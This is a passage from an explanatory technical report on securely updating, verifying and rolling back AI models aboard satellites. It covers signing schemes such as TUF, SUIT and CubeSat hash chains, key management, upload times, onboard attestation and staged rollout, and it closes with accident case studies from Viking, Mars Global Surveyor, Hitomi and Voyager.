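The timestamp key is used often, so it has to be on a connected computer, where an attacker is more likely to reach it. An attacker who has only that key can't approve a new file. The root keys can stay offline in separate buildings because their holders rarely need them. A mission can also require several signatures for one role, such as two from a group of three engineers.

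If someone steals the targets key, the root holders sign a new key list without it. They can also replace a root key, but the device accepts the change only if enough of the old root keys and enough of the new ones have signed it. The device therefore needs genuine root keys from the start, and a satellite gets them before launch.

*ASSURED* also describes Uptane, a version of TUF for cars. Uptane adds a service called the director, which selects the updates for each vehicle, and each vehicle sends back a signed report of the software on its components. In a satellite constellation, the model's supplier could similarly sign to approve the weights, and the satellite operator could sign to assign them to particular satellites, so an intruder at only one of the companies could not install a new model.

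### SUIT manifests

SUIT (Software Updates for Internet of Things) is a format from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards. A SUIT manifest is a small signed file that describes an update, the devices it is for and how to install it. Several organisations can sign the same manifest. Each manifest also has a sequence number, so a device can refuse one older than the manifest it already has. An operator who wants to return to an earlier model can sign a new manifest for it with a higher number.

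Moran and colleagues describe installation in five steps. The device verifies the manifest's signature, confirms that the update is meant for it, fetches the files, installs them and verifies the installed result. Before each start, the device verifies the files again, loads them and runs them. If the device uses secure boot, the start-up program must also check the manifest's signature. To save energy, the device can store its own authentication code after the first check and use it at later starts, as long as it can protect the code's key.

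The format also supports groups of components that have to change together. This suits onboard AI, because a new fire model may need a different alarm threshold and different image scaling. If a pass ends after the satellite has installed the new weights but not the new threshold, the new weights and old threshold could both have valid signatures and still give wrong results together.

SUIT is close to becoming a formal standard. The IETF's steering group, the IESG, has approved the manifest format, but it was still awaiting publication in July 2026, according to the IETF's *Software Updates for Internet of Things (suit)*. Related documents, including one on updates involving several independent organisations, were also in the IETF's queue. A contract signed now should name the exact draft version, since "SUIT-compliant" could otherwise refer to any of several drafts.

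### Versions for small satellites

In *Cubedate* (2023), Molina, Baccelli and colleagues adapted secure updates to CubeSats, small satellites made of 10-centimetre units. Their experiment, ThingSat, was orbiting at 500 kilometres on a CubeSat that another organisation operated. Several customers may share such a satellite without fully trusting one another or the operator. The team published an open-source implementation for RIOT, an operating system for small devices, and tested it.

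Gangwal and Paliwal (2024), in *CSUM*, object that Cubedate depends on a single trusted key and on signatures and encryption that may be too demanding for a CubeSat's computer. They instead use a chain of hashes. Before launch, the administrator chooses a random secret and hashes it thousands of times, and the satellite stores only the final result. Because nobody can practically reverse a hash, only the administrator knows the value before the stored one. Each update uses up one value, moving backwards along the chain.

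If U is the update, A the value stored on the satellite, B the administrator's next value and h the hash function, the administrator sends U together with a token T:

T = B ⊕ h(U ‖ A)

Here ‖ joins two pieces of data, and ⊕ combines them bit by bit in a way that applying the same value again undoes. The satellite calculates h(U ‖ A) from the update it received and combines it with T to recover B. It then checks that h(B) = A. If someone has altered the update, the satellite recovers a wrong value and the check fails. After a successful check, B replaces A, so a recording of the same update no longer works.

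In tests, the method validated 50,000 updates in 0.81 seconds, and verifying an ordinary signature took about 61 times as long. That difference hardly matters for an operator who sends one update a month. *Quantum-Resistant Security for Software Updates* (2021) measured signature checks for SUIT on RIOT, the same operating system that Cubedate uses. On a common low-power microcontroller, checking an Ed25519 signature, a widely used type, took 40 milliseconds with one library and almost two seconds with a more compact one. A CubeSat may need hours to receive the update, so even two seconds adds little to the total time. The method's speed is more useful if an attacker floods the satellite with fake updates to waste its power.

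CSUM also gives up some of TUF's protections. One administrator holds the secret behind the whole chain, so the basic scheme cannot require two approvals. The value stored on the satellite must stay secret too, because an attacker who has copied it and can hold back a genuine update could attach that update's authority to a different file. Gangwal and Paliwal assume that the administrator, ground station and satellite all remain secure, so their tests support using the scheme to protect the radio link more strongly than they support using it against a compromised ground segment.

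### Clocks and missed passes

TUF gives every signed list an expiry date so an attacker can't keep offering a device the same outdated list. To enforce the date, the device needs a reliable clock, but a satellite's clock can drift or reset after a power failure. On an unmodified cFS system, any application can also change the clock. Setting it back would make expired lists valid again, and setting it forward could make the satellite refuse every genuine update.

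Version counters don't need a clock, so they are a better main defence against old updates. The satellite has to keep its counter in memory that survives a restart and that ordinary applications can't change. It should also reject implausible jumps in the version number. If somebody mistakenly signs an update as version 4,000,000,000, the satellite may reject every later update with a normal version number.

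Expiry dates are still useful for limiting how long a stolen approval works, but they should allow for missed passes. A one-day approval suits a web server that checks for updates every hour, but all the approvals stored on a satellite would expire during a week in safe mode. Operators can avoid this by sending a freshly signed timestamp with each update. If an approval for software already in use expires, the satellite should report this in telemetry and keep running. If it shut down instead, an attacker could disable it by blocking the radio link until the approval expired.

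A missed pass can also block later updates. In the basic CSUM scheme, each token depends on the one before it, so a satellite that missed an update can't check the next until the operators resend the missed one. Signed manifests with increasing version numbers are easier to manage, because the satellite can go directly from version 5 to version 7 as long as the update contains the whole file.

### Keys that have to last 15 years

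Large communications satellites often work for 15 years, and in that time engineers leave, companies merge and the devices that store keys fail. If a mission has a single root key with a 10 per cent chance of becoming unusable over the satellite's life, it has the same chance of losing the ability to replace its other keys. If it has five root keys and any three are enough, the chance falls to about 0.9 per cent, provided the losses are independent, which they would not be if all five keys were kept in the same safe. A yearly exercise in which the holders sign a harmless test file would reveal a lost key while enough others remain to replace it.

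The cryptography can also become outdated. A large enough quantum computer could forge most types of signature in common use today. NIST proposed in a 2024 draft that US agencies stop using those types after 2035, but a satellite launched in 2027 could still be working in 2042. If its start-up code accepts only one type of signature and is stored in memory that can't be rewritten, the operators won't be able to switch to another.

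Small processors can already check several types of quantum-resistant signature. On the same microcontroller, Falcon took 15 milliseconds to check and needed about 58 kilobytes of program memory, while LMS took 123 milliseconds and needed 13 kilobytes. LMS relies only on hashes, whose security cryptographers understand well, but each signature uses up a one-time key. Signing two files with the same key could allow forgeries, so the ground team needs a reliable record of used keys for the whole mission. A sensible design for a long mission supports both a current signature type and a quantum-resistant one from launch, and requires both on updates to the start-up software.

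Small missions may lack the staff to manage keys this way. ESA describes a project to give CubeSats an onboard security module, with ground services for issuing certificates and managing keys. ESA lists reliable key management on such limited hardware as one of the main challenges.

### How long an upload takes

The forecasting model in ESA's trojan competition ran on the ground, but its 12.7 million weights can serve as an example for estimating upload time. At 32 bits per weight, the file is about 406 megabits. Sending it over an assumed uplink of 256 kilobits per second would take 26.5 minutes. At 8 bits per weight, the file would be about 102 megabits and take 6.6 minutes. The table gives the times for other speeds, without allowing for lost data or other traffic.

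| Uplink speed | 32 bits per weight | 8 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6 kbit/s | 11.8 hours | 2.9 hours |
| 100 kbit/s | 68 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 256 kbit/s | 26.5 minutes | 6.6 minutes |
| 1 Mbit/s | 6.8 minutes | 1.7 minutes |

With ten-minute passes at 256 kilobits per second, the 32-bit file needs three passes and the 8-bit file needs one. CubeSats often have much slower links, typically 9.6 to 100 kilobits per second according to Gangwal and Paliwal. At 9.6 kilobits per second, the 8-bit file needs 18 passes. ThingSat can transfer about 1,500 kilobytes a day, so the 8-bit file would take eight or nine days and the 32-bit file more than a month. The ESTCube-1 team told Willbold's group that uploading new flight software took several days to a week.

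Long uploads make security harder because part of the file waits for days in onboard storage, where radiation or another application could change it, and because operators may be tempted to skip a retransmission. Signatures add little to the upload time. Even a quantum-resistant signature of 2,400 bytes takes two seconds to send at 9.6 kilobits per second.

### Sending only the changes

Operators can shorten an upload by sending only the parts that differ from the version on board. *SateLight* (2025) describes a system that packages each application with everything it needs to run, calculates the differences on the ground and rebuilds the new version on the satellite.

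The amount of data saved by sending only the changes depends on how the engineers retrained the model. If they retrained only the last layers, which hold 5 per cent of the model's 12.7 million weights, the update contains 635,000 weights. At 8 bits per weight, sending it takes about 20 seconds at 256 kilobits per second. If they fine-tuned the whole model, almost every 32-bit weight may have changed slightly, so sending only the changes saves little. Converting the weights to 8 bits can help, because rounding removes many of the small changes.

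The satellite has to verify the complete rebuilt file, even if it has already checked a signature on the list of changes. Suppose the operators send the changes from version 6 to version 7, but one satellite missed an update and still has version 5. Applying genuine changes to that file would produce a model that nobody has tested. A flipped bit in the old file could also carry over into the new one. An attacker could create an untested model by mixing pieces of two approved versions, since each piece may pass its own check.

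Such a mix often makes an ordinary program crash or fail to start, but a mixed set of weights can load normally and produce believable labels, so the operators may not notice. The manifest should therefore contain the hashes of both the required old file and the complete new one. The satellite checks the old file before applying the changes and the new file afterwards, and keeps the old version until the new one has passed.

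The code that receives and stores the pieces needs testing too, because it handles the data before the satellite has verified the full file. Willbold's team found a serious flaw in a file-storage library that came with OPS-SAT's purchased software kit. Attackers could not reach the flaw on OPS-SAT, but more than 75 missions have used the same supplier's computer.

### Urgent updates and slow approval

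Independent builds, trigger searches and several signatures take time, and operators sometimes have little. ENISA recommends patching space systems regularly, while Hammadeh and colleagues warn against monthly patches for spacecraft. These positions seem to conflict, but they are easier to reconcile if the mission treats ground computers and spacecraft separately. Operators can patch a control-centre workstation every month and reinstall it if something goes wrong. A bad update to flight software can end the mission, so leaving a known flaw unpatched may be the smaller risk if attackers can't reach it.

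Requiring more signatures makes approval slower. Suppose each of three signers has a 90 per cent chance of being available within an hour. If all three must sign, the team can approve an urgent update within the hour about 73 per cent of the time. If any two are enough, the figure is 97 per cent. However, requiring only two signatures weakens protection against key theft. If each key has an independent 1 per cent chance of being in an attacker's hands, the chance that the attacker can approve an update rises from one in a million to about three in 10,000. Adding signers in other time zones can reduce the delay without lowering the number of signatures required.

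A mission can prepare most of its emergency response in advance. For the fire-reporting satellite, the procedure might be as follows.

1. **Limit the harm first.** Operators send a short, previously tested command that stops the model's alerts and sends images to the ground for people to check. This takes seconds to upload and is easy to reverse.
2. **Use an approved file if one exists.** An earlier model that has already passed every test is usually safer than a new one written overnight.
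3. **Keep any new change small.** A corrected alarm threshold needs less testing than a retrained model.
4. **Keep the quick checks.** Two people compare the file's hash with the test record and sign it. The team runs the file on a ground copy of the satellite with known fire images. Slower work, such as a full trigger search, can follow within a fixed number of days.
5. **Start with one satellite.** If the mission has several, the team watches the first through at least a few orbits before updating the others.
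6. **End the exception.** If the file does not pass the full review by the deadline, the operators replace it. They enforce this deadline from the ground, because an automatic onboard cut-off could act on a wrong clock.

An emergency key that skips the onboard signature check would defeat the design's other protections, much as an ordinary command could disable OPS-SAT's block on critical commands. Attackers could also fake an emergency, for example by forging a warning from a supplier, to get tired engineers to approve a malicious "fix". Someone other than the person who prepared the update should confirm that the emergency is real by calling the supplier on a number already on file.

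## Checking a model in orbit and recovering from a bad one

When a new model arrives on a satellite with a valid signature, the operators still have to test whether it works there. A cautious team checks the stored file, loads the model, tries it on known inputs and then lets it process live data without using the results. The team starts using the results only after these checks, and on one satellite first.

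### Checking the stored file

The satellite computes the hash of the stored weights and sends it to the ground, where operators compare it with the hash of the approved file. A match shows that the weights have not changed since approval, but a mismatch does not identify what altered them. Shigol and colleagues list radiation and deliberately induced hardware faults as possible causes, and an interrupted write or an intruder could also cause a mismatch.

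Operators can learn more by having the satellite hash the file in small blocks. The 12.7 million weights of the forecasting model used earlier, at 8 bits each, would fill about 3,100 blocks of four kilobytes. Even at 9.6 kilobits per second, the satellite could send all the block hashes in 83 seconds, then each altered block in about 3.5 seconds. A single flipped bit suggests radiation, but thousands of changes in one layer do not. This is only a clue, because an attacker who knows the model well might change just one important weight. Operators should copy the altered blocks to the ground before repairing the file, because the repair destroys the evidence.

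The processor uses a copy of the model's weights held in working memory. Radiation or another program can change that copy while the stored file stays intact, so the satellite should check both if its software allows it.

### Secure boot and attestation

A compromised computer could report the hash that the operators expect. Secure boot makes this harder by verifying the software that checks the model. Start-up code in read-only memory verifies the signature on the next program before running it. That program verifies the flight software, which verifies the model's application, weights and settings. If the chain stops at the flight software, nothing checks the weights. Secure boot also runs only at start-up, so it can't detect changes made while the satellite is running, and a satellite may run for months without restarting.

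Operators can't watch a satellite start up, but they can request an attestation, a signed report of the software it is running. At each step of the start-up, the running program records the hash of the next one in a protected chip before starting it. The operators send a random number, which the chip signs together with the recorded hashes, using a key that never leaves the chip. Because the number is different each time, compromised software can't reuse an old report.

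Suppose the operators send version 7 of a model, but an intruder on the payload computer keeps version 6 running and changes the version number in telemetry to 7. The telemetry would look normal, but the attestation would contain the hash of version 6. If version 7 itself has a backdoor, however, the attestation will show that the satellite is running version 7 without revealing the backdoor.

A small satellite may not have a protected chip, and nobody can add one after launch. Its operators can still check the model by having the computer hash a fresh random number together with the whole weights file. The computer needs the real weights to return the correct hash, but an intruder with enough spare storage could pass the check by keeping a clean copy.

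### Known test inputs

Next, the operators run the model on inputs whose outputs they already have from a ground copy. For InnoCube's attitude controller, 1,000 inputs of 39 numbers each would take 156 kilobytes at four bytes per number, and the team could send them in batches. If the ground copy uses the same processor and software, the outputs should match exactly. On different hardware, rounding can cause small differences, so the team should decide in advance how large a difference it will accept.

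This test can reveal a damaged AI chip, wrong image scaling, or new weights running with an old alarm threshold. It won't reveal a backdoor unless one of the test images contains the trigger. A malicious application could also recognise a fixed set of test images and return stored answers, which is a reason to send a few new ones each time. Stored images don't test the camera, so the operators should also photograph a place whose appearance or temperature they know.

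### Running the model without authority

In a trial without authority, the new model processes live data alongside the old one. The satellite records both models' outputs but acts only on the old model's. Unlike a fixed set of test inputs, live data reflects the current season and the camera's ageing, and it may contain a backdoor's trigger.

Suppose the fire-reporting satellite takes 5,000 images a day, and one image in 10,000 contains a trigger that makes the new model miss a fire. A one-week trial would cover 35,000 images, with 3.5 triggers on average and a 97 per cent chance of at least one. If the old model detects the fires that the new one misses, their outputs will differ on those images.

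Reviewers still have to find those few images among the harmless disagreements. If the models differ on 2 per cent of images, there will be 700 to examine after a week. Reviewers can start with the fires that only the old model reported. But if the backdoor entered several versions ago and survived fine-tuning, both models will miss the same fires, so the trial will show nothing unusual.

Running two models also takes extra power. If a satellite has only enough power to run both on half its images, the trial must be twice as long.

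Testing a new model without letting it control the satellite is less informative when the model is a controller. The torques it computes aren't applied, so the trial can't show how its errors would build up if it were steering. Only live control can show that, as in InnoCube's tests during passes.

### One satellite, then more

Wang recommends treating model updates as controlled, auditable changes, with staged rollout and a way to return to the previous model. An operator with 40 satellites might activate a new model on one, then on ten, then on the rest. If the first satellite follows a similar path to one still running the old model, the operator can compare how the two versions label the same places.

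The first stage limits the damage from an obvious fault but may miss a rare one. If a fault occurs on average once in every 50 days of satellite operation, the chance of seeing it within a week is 13 per cent with one satellite and 75 per cent with ten. Operators who move from one satellite to all 40 after a week without faults will therefore have learned little about rare ones.

The activation command can include a time limit. For example, if the operators don't confirm the new model within three days, the satellite automatically reverts to the old one. A few missed passes might make it revert unnecessarily, but that usually does less harm than leaving a bad model running on a satellite nobody can reach. The limit should be measured with an elapsed-time counter that applications can't alter, rather than the satellite's ordinary clock.

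### Checking the model's answers in service

Once the model is in use, operators can download some of its input images and answers, then run the same weights on those images on the ground. Different answers suggest that something went wrong in orbit. Matching answers don't rule out a backdoor in the approved file, because the ground copy would have it too. To find such a backdoor, operators need to compare the model's answers with those of a person or of a model trained independently, from a different starting model and on different data.

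| Hash of stored weights | Same weights on the ground | Person or independent model | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Same answer | Agrees | No sign of a fault in this image |
| Matches | Same answer | Disagrees | Ordinary error, deceptive scene, or a backdoor in the approved file |
| Matches | Different answer | Either | Fault in working memory or the processor, wrong settings, or a program that changes the model's inputs or answers |
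| Differs | Either | Either | Radiation, a failed write or an attacker changed the stored file |

The operators, or a program separate from the model's application, should choose the images. Otherwise, a compromised application could send only those it had labelled correctly.

### How long a random review takes

Suppose the trial missed the backdoor in the fire-detection model because the old version had it too. The satellite still takes 5,000 images a day, and the trigger still appears in one of every 10,000. The operators have people check a random 1 per cent of the images.

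- The trigger appears in 5,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.5 images a day.
- Reviewers see 1 per cent of those, or 0.005 a day.
- The expected wait for the first reviewed case is 1 ÷ 0.005 = 200 days.

By then, the model would have missed about 100 fires. Reviewers would also have a 16 per cent chance of not seeing a case in a full year. These figures assume that they recognise a missed fire every time they see one. If they recognise it half the time, the expected wait doubles to 400 days.

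Reviewing 10 per cent of the images would shorten the wait to 20 days, but people would have to check 500 images a day instead of 50. Choosing the 50 more carefully helps more. Suppose other satellites and ground crews report fires at places shown in 50 of the day's images, including every place where the trigger makes the model miss one. If the reviewers check those 50, they should see the first case in about two days. This method would miss a backdoor that causes false alarms, and it fails wherever nobody else reports fires, so the operators should also keep a smaller random sample.

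### Onboard intrusion and anomaly detection

An intrusion detector looks for signs of an attack in a spacecraft's commands, messages and programs, while an anomaly detector looks for any unusual behaviour, including ordinary faults. Neither is likely to detect a backdoored image model, because a false "no fire" label is sent in a normal message from the right application. They are more likely to detect an intruder trying to replace the model.

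The satellite Deloitte-1 carries an intrusion detector named Silent Shield, according to Meyers' article *AI-Powered On-Orbit Intrusion Detection Becomes a New Line of Defense* on Kratos' website. The detector runs separately from the systems it monitors to avoid interfering with them. Its developer, the consulting firm Deloitte, has used the detector's data to train machine-learning models on the ground. The article is evidence that such a detector can fly, but not of how well it works, because it relies on company statements and gives no detection or false-alarm rate.

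*Towards Resilient Intrusion Detection in CubeSats* (2026), a review, describes what it calls the first operational intrusion detector designed for CubeSats. Its developers train the model on the ground and send improved versions as software updates. But they relied on drone data, and the review warns that the detector may miss more attacks or raise more false alarms on a real CubeSat. The review also discusses a design that compares computer activity with the satellite's physical state, which could help a detector adjust as the satellite's normal behaviour changes.

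A firewall blocks messages that break fixed rules, so it doesn't need examples of attacks to learn from. *Stargate* (2026) tested one for the CubeSat Space Protocol, a common way for the parts of a small satellite to exchange messages. The firewall blocked the representative attacks in all four categories tested, including commands from an unauthorised device, a flood of messages and an attempt to change the clock. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the firewall would block an unusual command that operators needed in an emergency.

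A detector makes so many decisions that even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. One that examines telemetry every second and wrongly raises an alarm 0.1 per cent of the time would do so about 86 times a day, or more than 31,000 times a year. Shigol and colleagues say that machine learning has seen limited use in detecting attacks on satellites, despite promising test results, because false alarms have serious consequences and labelled data is scarce. They also found telemetry-based fault detection especially vulnerable to attack, so a detector that uses a learned model needs the same checks as any other onboard AI.

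A detector can itself disrupt a mission. A security specialist told Meyers that the operators of one academic experiment had to stop it almost immediately because the detector's logs had filled the spacecraft's drive. A fixed storage limit for the logs would prevent this. Within that limit, the detector should keep the earliest entries and a running count. If it always overwrote the oldest entries instead, an attacker could erase the record of the break-in by triggering more alarms.

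### Returning to a working version

Operators who suspect a model should first take away its authority, using a command that doesn't pass through the model or its application. On some spacecraft, the radio hardware can carry out a few emergency commands by itself, such as cutting power to the payload computer. These still work if the flight software has crashed.

The satellite also needs to keep an older version of its software in memory that applications and ordinary commands can't overwrite. Its start-up program can switch to this version automatically. The program adds one to a counter before each attempt to start the new software, and the new software resets the counter to zero after passing its own tests. If the counter reaches three, the start-up program loads the older version.

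Automatic rollback to an earlier version protects a satellite whose new software keeps crashing between passes. It does nothing about a backdoored model, which normally starts without trouble, so operators must also be able to order a rollback themselves. They should then mark every result since the bad model's activation as doubtful, not only those already known to be wrong.

If the problem affects more than the model, the spacecraft can enter safe mode. Safe mode should work without any learned model, using its own simple programs to find the Sun, charge the batteries and listen for commands.

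### When rollback protection blocks a rollback

Rollback protection, such as the version counter described earlier, can also stop operators from restoring an old version that worked. Suppose version 6 of a model was sound and version 7 turns out to have a backdoor. The satellite's counter is at 7, so it rejects version 6, whoever sends it. A command to switch off the counter would let the operators restore version 6, but an attacker could use the same command to install version 2.

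It is safer to sign the old weights again under a higher version number, here version 8, as with SUIT manifests. If the satellite still stores those weights, it needs only a new manifest, and a one-kilobyte manifest takes less than a second to send even at 9.6 kilobits per second. The signers should first confirm that the old weights work with the current application and settings.

A satellite that is out of contact can't wait for a new manifest, so the manifest for version 7 can name version 6 as an approved fallback. The satellite can leave its minimum permitted version at 6 until the operators confirm that the trial of version 7 succeeded. An attacker who made the satellite restart repeatedly during the trial could bring back version 6, but nothing older.

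The protected emergency software is a harder case because it may be as old as the satellite and have flaws that engineers discovered after launch, yet the satellite must always accept it or risk losing its last means of recovery. Designers can reduce the risk from such flaws by limiting the software to keeping the satellite powered, checking commands and accepting signed updates. It doesn't need to run a model or control the camera.

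### Three authorised uploads that contributed to a loss

Three official accident reports each describe operators sending a spacecraft wrong data that they were authorised to send. None of the spacecraft used onboard AI. A signature check would not have stopped any of these uploads, because the right people had approved them.

On November 19, 1982, controllers sent Viking Lander 1 a new charging sequence to try to extend the life of its ageing batteries, and the Mars lander never replied, according to *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (Mudgway, 1983). NASA's mission page gives the date as November 11. The team soon realised that it had written the sequence over the settings that kept the main antenna pointing at Earth. One of the lander's two receivers had already failed, and the other was permanently connected to that antenna, so the lander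 could probably neither send nor receive.

Ten months earlier, the team had sent a backup program that would make the lander start transmitting automatically if it received no commands for about two months. But the backup relied on the same antenna. Engineers spent four months trying to restore contact, partly by using an old simulation program to work out where the antenna would point if it used battery settings as angles.

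Before a pass, ground staff normally checked that the station had loaded the commands correctly. Like a hash, that check could confirm that the commands matched the team's originals, but not that they would write to the right place in memory. Running the commands in the simulation program before the upload might have shown the antenna moving. Software that refused to overwrite memory areas listed as in use might have caught the mistake even earlier.

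In June 2006, the Mars Global Surveyor team tried to correct a harmless difference between the spacecraft's two redundant control systems but sent the correction to the wrong memory address, according to NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007). The mistake disabled the limits on solar panel movement and corrupted the direction in which the main antenna would point in an emergency.

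The spacecraft worked normally for five months. On November 2, a routine command drove a solar panel against its mechanical stop. The fault-protection software treated the panel as stuck and turned the spacecraft to an emergency position, which exposed one battery to the Sun. The battery overheated, and the power software wrongly treated this as overcharging and stopped charging it. Both batteries were probably empty within 12 hours. Because the antenna was pointing away from Earth, controllers couldn't see what was happening.

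The review board found that the team had followed its procedures, but the procedures were inadequate. It planned to recommend closer review of unusual changes to stored data before upload, according to JPL's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss*. A full readout of the spacecraft's memory had revealed the original harmless difference. Another readout in the five months after the June upload, compared with the expected contents, might have revealed the damage.

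In 2016, the Japanese X-ray satellite Hitomi needed new thruster settings after it extended a long instrument boom in orbit. The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), from Japan's space agency, JAXA, explains that an operator at a support company had to copy numbers from one software tool into another and change the negative ones to positive. The operator had used the tools before but never for this task, had no manual, and left the negative numbers negative. A colleague was supposed to check the result on a simulator, but the spoken request was unclear and nobody did. JAXA ordered the upload without noticing that the check was missing, and the settings went up on February 28.

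The satellite didn't use the wrong thruster settings until March 26, when an unrelated problem arose. Its attitude software wrongly calculated that the satellite was turning, and the reaction wheels started a real rotation by counteracting the false one. When the momentum stored in the wheels exceeded its limit, the satellite switched to a safe mode that used the thrusters. With the wrong settings, the thrusters made it spin faster until its solar panels broke off.

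JAXA later simulated the thrusters with the wrong settings and saw the same acceleration, so the skipped simulator check would probably have exposed the error. It would not have prevented the original attitude problem.

The wrong values uploaded to Mars Global Surveyor and Hitomi did their worst damage weeks or months later, when the spacecraft were in an emergency mode. A team that updates an onboard model should therefore test failure and recovery as well as normal operation. The team should force the new model to fail on a ground copy of the satellite, put that copy into safe mode, and restore the old model with the settings now on board the real satellite.

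### A successful repair

Voyager 1 shows that a remote repair can be possible when a spacecraft still receives commands and can return a copy of its memory. NASA (2024) reports that on November 14, 2023, the probe stopped sending readable data but still received commands and otherwise operated normally. The cause was a failed memory chip, not a bad upload. Engineers commanded the affected computer to return a full copy of its memory. They traced the fault to a chip holding about 3 per cent of it, according to *NASA's Voyager 1 spacecraft finally phones home after 5 months*.

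According to Scientific American, the lost code was too large to fit in any one place, so the engineers split it up and stored the pieces wherever there was room. A signal took more than 22.5 hours to reach Voyager 1, so they waited almost two days for the result. On April 20, 2024, the probe returned readable engineering data (JPL, *Voyager Team Celebrates Engineering Data Return*, 2024), and all its remaining science instruments later resumed work.

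The engineers could take five months because the probe kept its power and its command link. Viking had lost its link, and Mars Global Surveyor had only hours of power left. The Voyager team needed to write code to new places in memory, and a memory command with a wrong address led to the loss of Mars Global Surveyor. Removing every such command before launch would prevent that mistake but could make a repair like Voyager's impossible. A mission that keeps these commands should require the same approvals for them as for updates, test each use on a ground copy, and read the memory back afterwards.
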